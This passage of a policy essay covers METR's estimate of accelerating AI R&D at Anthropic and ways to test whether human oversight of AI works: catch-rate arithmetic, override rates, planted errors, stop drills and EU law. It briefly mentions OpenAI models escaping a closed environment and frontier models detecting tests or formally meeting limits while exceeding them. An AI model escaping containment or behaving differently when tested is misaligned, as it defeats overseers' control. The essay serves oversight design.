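METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. When METR included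 models from all developers, that figure fell to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for this. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also used AI tokens supplied by Anthropic, mostly to analyse data, so Anthropic's models presumably helped with the assessment.

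Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) interprets the assessment as meaning that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away if the trend continues. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were becoming harder to measure.

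Google DeepMind's statements are difficult to reconcile. In October, according to Decrypt, the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, the lab's chief called self-improvement a significant factor in its stronger position, according to *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026). Both statements could be true if research is getting harder and AI's help keeps progress steady, but neither shows this.

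### What METR's estimate does to the forecast

EleutherAI assumed that AI speeds up its developers by only 20%. If Anthropic's progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI is about 80%. AI labour would then equal human labour in less than two months instead of a year. This conversion is rough, because METR measured benchmark scores and its baseline period already included some help from AI. The low end of METR's range is close to EleutherAI's assumption, while at the high end AI labour would already exceed human labour.

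A lab that starts later on the path would have less time to act, but its long-run forecast would be less severe. If AI already does much more of the work and the uncooperative share is still only 5%, leakage must be lower than EleutherAI estimated. Putting the 80% into EleutherAI's formulas gives a leakage rate of about 0.047 and a long-run uncooperative share of about 17%, instead of 25%.

For oversight to keep pace, AI has to speed up finding and fixing faults about as much as it speeds up everything else, and these estimates don't measure that separately. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company cannot assume safety will keep pace. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so they had some contact with the work.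 That contact will decrease if agents need less help, unless the company deliberately maintains it.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules and for companies to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI has shown it can act quickly on a warning. After the July break-in, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring.

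In August OpenAI placed further restrictions on its Astra models because of their possible cyber capabilities. In the following week, the affected research used 59% less computing power on Astra, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of that drop. The restrictions may well have made the work safer by moving it away from the most worrying model, but they freed very little computing power for monitoring. A lab that wanted to triple its monitoring would therefore have to set aside computing power for it.

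## How can one tell whether oversight is still meaningful?

A lab that triples its monitoring or a ministry that hires a second reviewer still has to find out whether the extra checking stops any errors. Researchers have proposed several standards for judging whether oversight works, and European law contains two more. These standards mostly describe what an overseer should have, which is easier to specify than to measure.

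### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that an overseer can do this only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, meaning that they can change what the system does or what follows from it. They need epistemic access, meaning that they know enough to see the danger and choose an action that would avert it. They need self-control, which a bored or exhausted person may lack. Finally, they need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

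Some arrangements that appear to provide oversight fail these conditions. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, standardised grades with an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower results than their teachers had predicted. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group lacked causal power because it could not change how Ofqual used the algorithm. Student protests led the government to drop the algorithm's A-level grades within a week.

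*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control. Control means technical limits and operating procedures that prevent failures before or while a system runs. Oversight means finding failures, correcting them and giving people reasons to avoid future ones, and much of it happens afterwards. The closed environment that OpenAI's models escaped in July was a control, and the later investigation was oversight. An overseer who spots a failure can prevent the harm only if a control is available. A bank can rely on detecting fraud afterwards because it can often reverse the payment, but nobody can reverse the theft of a model's files.

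Manheim and Homewood think any oversight requires the ability to detect failures. They also put the burden of proof on whoever builds or deploys the system, and saying that there is a human in the loop does not meet it. The company should state which risk each safeguard covers, what people do, what has to be true for the safeguard to work, how it could fail and when someone will review it.

These standards are harder to meet when the overseer is less capable than the system. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six arrangements on six requirements from political theory, including whether an outside body can correct or stop the system and whether the people it affects can contest its decisions. The arrangements ranged from American courts' use of sentencing software to AI labs' voluntary commitments.

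The power to stop a system depended mostly on the law. The US Food and Drug Administration can recall a medical device even if its staff don't understand every detail of the software, and Rost rated it "strong" on this requirement. Britain's AI Security Institute employs experts to test frontier models but cannot block a release, and Rost rated it "failing". Contesting a decision, or giving the public reasons they can assess, requires somebody to understand the decision, and most of the arrangements were weak at this. A regulator could therefore keep the power to shut down an AI system long after losing the ability to judge when to do so.

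### Overseers with different jobs

Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, objects that most research treats oversight as one kind of activity. The law uses human overseers in three ways: as final decision-makers, as operators of a system, and as inputs in a supply chain. Examples might be a judge who reads a risk score, a safety driver in a self-driving car, and a contract worker who checks posts that software has flagged.

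*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding aims for oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than either the person or the AI would alone. *Don't blame me* (2026), which reports an experiment involving a drone crash, suggests that overseers need knowledge and a real choice if their role is to prevent harm, but that both may matter less if the aim is only to improve performance.

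Oversight serves different purposes, which is a good argument against a single pass mark for all of it. A hearing before a judge may be worth having even if it rarely changes the sentence, because a defendant has a right to be heard. That reason doesn't justify keeping a safety driver who rarely prevents a crash. But the purpose can be stated in advance, and if it is to stop harmful errors, someone can count how many the overseer stops.

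### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, such as explicit consent, but a person who has consented can still demand that a human intervene.

A company can't avoid the article just by having someone click "approve". Spain's data protection authority says in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. When someone requests a human review, European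 guidance quoted by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office calls for a thorough assessment that includes any new information from the person who requested it.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in Article 22 of the GDPR. It ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The article still covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, so an organisation benefits from showing that a person took part. The same organisation holds most of the evidence on whether that person made any difference.

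Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, mainly requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system.

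An overseer can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, but Sterz and colleagues interpret the word "effectively" as a minimum standard. Gaube and colleagues point out that regulators will struggle to test compliance because the criteria are hard to measure.

They have some time to work on this, because Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. That law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. By October, the standards bodies had published only one standard, on how providers manage quality. The dates below, except the GDPR's, come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its researchers updated in October 2026.

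| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on solely automated decisions | Applied since May 2018 |
| AI Act bans on practices such as social scoring | Applied since February 2025 |
| AI Act duties for makers of general-purpose models | Applied since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| AI Act ban on "nudification" apps | Applied since 2 December 2026 |
| Human oversight of high-risk uses such as hiring | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
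| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

A ministry that used AI to write policy advice would probably fall outside both articles. Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about themselves, and the AI Act does not list advising ministers on policy as a high-risk use. For officials who use AI to analyse AI governance, any standard will therefore mostly have to be voluntary.

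Under the EDPS guidance, which is not a legal interpretation, an organisation should presume that a system is making the decisions if people rely heavily on its recommendations, and should supervise it accordingly. This presumption is a good candidate for a default rule. The organisation would then need evidence that its officials affect the decisions before it could claim otherwise.

### How many errors does oversight stop?

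An overseer stops an error only by reviewing the output that contains it, noticing the error, objecting to it, and having the objection take effect before it is too late. The share of errors that oversight stops is therefore

share reviewed × share noticed × share objected to × share of objections that take effect in time

Suppose an official reviews all of an AI system's recommendations, notices 40% of the errors and objects to 70% of those, and half of the objections take effect in time. Each share applies only to the errors counted in the step before, so oversight stops 1 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.14, or 14%, of the errors. The office could still truthfully report that a person reviews every recommendation.

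| Change to the example | Errors stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| The official notices every error | 35% |
| The official objects to every error they notice | 20% |
| Every objection takes effect in time | 28% |
| The official reviews a random quarter, and notices 90% of the errors there | 8% |
| The official reviews a quarter that contains half the errors, and notices 90% of them | 16% |

Reviewing fewer recommendations more carefully helps only if the office can tell where the errors are likely to be. In this example, the quarter of recommendations reviewed by the official must contain at least 44% of the errors to match the original 14%.

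The calculation also helps identify which remedy to try. Officials who miss errors need better information or more time, while those who notice errors but don't object may need protection from their managers. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers at Polish job centres could override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into categories. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Training their advisers to spot more errors would have achieved little.

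The formula leaves out the errors that overseers introduce. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the official stops seven of them. If the official also overrules 1% of the 950 correct recommendations, that adds nine or ten errors. The office would be better off without this oversight unless the seven errors it stopped were more serious than the ones it added.

### Three offices with the same override rate

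The easiest figure to collect is how often officials overrule the AI. Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 recommendations and overrule 20.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overruled | Correct ones overruled | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with excellent officials and a good AI system | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B, with inattentive officials and a worse system | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
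| C, with officials who overrule at random | 100 | 2 | 18 | 98 |

All three offices have an override rate of 2%, but Office A stops every error and Office C stops almost none. A low override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether officials are catching errors. Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool, but says it also raises questions about whether the officers were exercising their own judgement.

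The override rate is more useful alongside an independent estimate of how often the AI is wrong. If 10% of its recommendations are wrong and officials overrule 2%, they stop at most a fifth of the errors. A low override rate can then show that oversight is failing, but a high one still can't show that it is working, because officials may be overruling correct recommendations. A target for overrides would make things worse, since the easiest way to meet it is to behave like Office C.

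### Planting errors

Airport security tests this more directly. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons and other threats into luggage X-rays at unpredictable times, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends similar methods for people who supervise automated decisions. A ministry could plant a false citation in an AI-written assessment, change a probability, or remove an option that officials ought to consider.

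Suppose officials catch 7 of 50 planted errors. The best estimate of the rate at which they catch such errors is 14%, but 50 is a small sample. A standard way to find the 95% range, known as Wilson's method, is to keep every possible rate p for which the observed 0.14 is within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.14 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/50)

If officials catch 7 of 50 errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 26%. If they caught 12 of 50 after a training course, the improvement could easily be chance. Catching 28 of 200, the same proportion as 7 of 50, would narrow the range to between 10% and 19%.

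The planted errors also need to be spread across many documents. An official who skims a document may miss all ten errors in it, so 50 errors in five documents provide much less information than one error in each of 50 documents. A small office that receives 40 assessments a year would need to pool its results with other offices or wait a long time for a precise answer.

More seriously, people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Officials who catch every false citation may still miss an argument that depends on a mistaken theory. The organisers could reuse real mistakes that came to light later, and ask outsiders to invent others. They should also include some that are hard to find, since an office that wants a good score has an incentive to plant easy ones.

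When organisers test oversight by planting errors, somebody has to remove any that officials miss before those errors affect a real decision. If the organisers step in as soon as an official objects, they learn whether officials notice errors and object, but not whether anyone would have acted on the objection. They should therefore let the objection proceed as far as is safe.

### Deciding first, and stopping the system

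Having officials record their own decisions before they see the AI's can reduce automation bias and also test how well they judge its advice. Suppose an official and the AI initially disagree on 40 cases, and later evidence shows that the AI was right in 30 and the official in 10. An official who switches to the AI's answer in 27 of the 30 cases and 9 of the 10 defers 90% of the time whether or not the AI is right. One who switches in 27 of the 30 but only 3 of the 10 can tell good advice from bad.

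The method separates real agreement from deference, which an override rate cannot do. It works only if the office eventually learns who was right, which is much harder for a treaty than for an X-ray. It is also unsuitable for decisions that officials must make in seconds.

For those, and for AI agents that act on their own, the most important test may be a drill in stopping the system. Sterz and colleagues count a broken stop button as a "pseudo-option", since it only seems to give the overseer power. A drill can find such faults, and it should also measure the time from the first warning until the system stops. If it takes 15 minutes to decide, 35 to reach someone with the authority to give the order, and 20 for engineers to carry it out, stopping the system takes 70 minutes, even if the button itself works instantly.

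The organisers should check that the work has stopped, because it may have moved to other models, as much of it did when OpenAI restricted Astra in August. A few successful drills don't prove much, since a system that failed to stop one time in four would still pass ten independent drills in a row about 6% of the time. Rost also notes that frontier models can often detect when someone is testing them, so a model that stops in a drill might behave differently in an emergency.

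| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | That officials stop too few errors, if the AI's error rate is known | Whether the overrides are correct |
| Planted errors | How many errors officials notice, object to and perhaps stop | Kinds of error nobody thought to plant |
| Deciding first without AI | Whether officials can tell good advice from bad | Urgent decisions, and questions that never get a clear answer |
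| Stop drill | Whether an order to stop takes effect in time | Whether anyone would know when to give the order |

An office that can use only two of these should probably choose planted errors and stop drills. Together, they test whether people notice an error, object to it and stop the system in time.

### Testing AI-written advice on AI

Suppose a law like the one Amodei proposes makes labs wait before they use a new model to build the next one, and a lab asks the regulator to waive the wait. An AI system reads the lab's file and writes a report in favour of the waiver. An official agrees and signs it. The regulator can check whether the signature is meaningful by asking whether the official could have used independent information to reach a different conclusion, and whether that conclusion would have changed the decision.

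The regulator can use an old waiver application to test whether officials are free to disagree with a report. It gives 20 officials a report that recommends granting the waiver, and another 20 a report, based on the same file, that recommends refusing it. If 18 of the first group grant it and 17 of the second refuse it, the report is determining their decisions. If 18 of the first group and 16 of the second grant it, the officials are at least judging the file for themselves, though they could still all be wrong.

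Sterz and colleagues warn that officials who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may let errors pass to avoid justifying themselves. The regulator could ask for the same explanation whether an official accepts or rejects the system's advice.

One can test whether the information is independent by listing the facts the recommendation depends on and tracing where each came from. If the lab or the AI supplied all of them, the official can check only whether they are consistent. Rost calls an extreme version of this "self-referential opacity", in which the supervised organisation also designs, runs and interprets the supervision. More disclosure doesn't solve this, because nobody outside the organisation can judge what it discloses. The regulator needs at least some facts from elsewhere, such as the results of a test it has rerun or a report from an evaluator inside the lab. A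 second AI model is a poor substitute, since it may make the same mistakes as the first.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in only partly met these standards. The investigators caught their analysis agents' mistakes, so they could clearly reach their own conclusions, but they depended on OpenAI, the company under investigation, for data.

The dates partly show whether a different conclusion would have changed the decision. If the minister has already announced the waiver, or the lab has already started work, the official's objection is too late. The regulator can also look up what happened to earlier objections. If there are none, it can plant a flaw serious enough to justify rejecting an application and see whether the objection reaches the minister.

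An official has to meet all three conditions in the same case. An official may be free to reject minor applications, have good sources inside one lab, and have once persuaded a minister to change a footnote, yet still have no influence on the waiver.

### Gradual decline and sudden failure

Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough. Rost suggests that there may be a level of AI capability beyond which good institutions can't compensate, but the evidence for this is thin. Of the six requirements, Rost rated three as strained or failing for sentencing software, one for medical devices, three for the EU AI Act, four for Britain's institute, and all six for the labs' voluntary commitments. Sentencing software is the simplest technology on this list, but it did worse than medical devices, which have a powerful regulator. The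 ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost acknowledges that weak institutions could explain the pattern as well as capable AI could.

The four steps in the calculation suggest that oversight can decline gradually or fail suddenly. Officials will probably notice a smaller share of errors as AI systems do work that is harder to follow, and this decline may be gradual. But their ability to act in time can disappear abruptly. If officials need 70 minutes to stop an agent, and the agent needs two hours to do something irreversible, they can prevent the harm by acting promptly. If a new version is twice as fast and needs only one hour, the share of such errors they can stop falls to zero.

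A gradual decline is easier to overlook. If each of the four shares in the example falls by a tenth, to 90%, 36%, 63% and 45%, oversight stops about 9% of errors instead of 14%, a loss of about a third, although no single step looks much worse. As in EleutherAI's model, there may be no moment when people obviously hand over control, so an office that waits for one may never act.

An organisation therefore has to choose its own minimum, based on how much harm it can accept, and should do so before it sees the test results. If an AI system makes 50 serious errors a year and the organisation can tolerate ten, oversight has to stop 80% of them. Oversight that stops 14% would be good enough only if the system made no more than 11 serious errors a year, though improving the AI may be easier than improving the overseers.

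If the minimum catch rate is 20%, catching 7 of 50 planted errors doesn't show whether reviewers meet it, because their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. When the possible harm is severe, the office should treat that result as a failure until it has better evidence.

### When oversight fails the test

The office should first fix the step where the most errors go uncaught. Requiring another signature is easy, but it won't help if both signers read the same AI-written summary. If officials understand the problem but object too late, the office can delay the system's action until they have had time to respond.

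Sometimes no repair to the oversight is good enough. Gaube and colleagues list what to do then as an open question, and Manheim and Homewood stress that meaningful supervision is not always possible. The office can still give the AI a smaller job. A system that recommends whether to grant a waiver could instead find the relevant test records and leave the recommendation to a person. This is slower, but officials can check a record more easily than a recommendation.

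Another possibility is to rely more on control. The Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices specify in advance which changes they may make without a new review, and any other change requires one. Rost suggests that regulators could treat frontier AI similarly by fixing capability thresholds and evaluation methods beforehand. This would let people set the limits when they have time to think. However, the method would stop working if an AI system learned to comply with the limits formally while exceeding them in practice.

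If the office keeps using a system that its officials can't meaningfully oversee, it should follow the EDPS's advice and treat the decisions as automated. It should tell the people affected and stop counting the official's signature as a safety measure. The EDPS also warns against using human oversight to justify deploying a defective system. This is the main temptation at this point, because the system is already in place and officials are already signing the decisions.

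For some decisions, such as whether a lab may train a much more capable model, the remaining risk will be too great, and the office will have to make them without the AI. That is practical only if the office still employs people who can do the work. It will know whether it has such people if it regularly handles some cases without AI.
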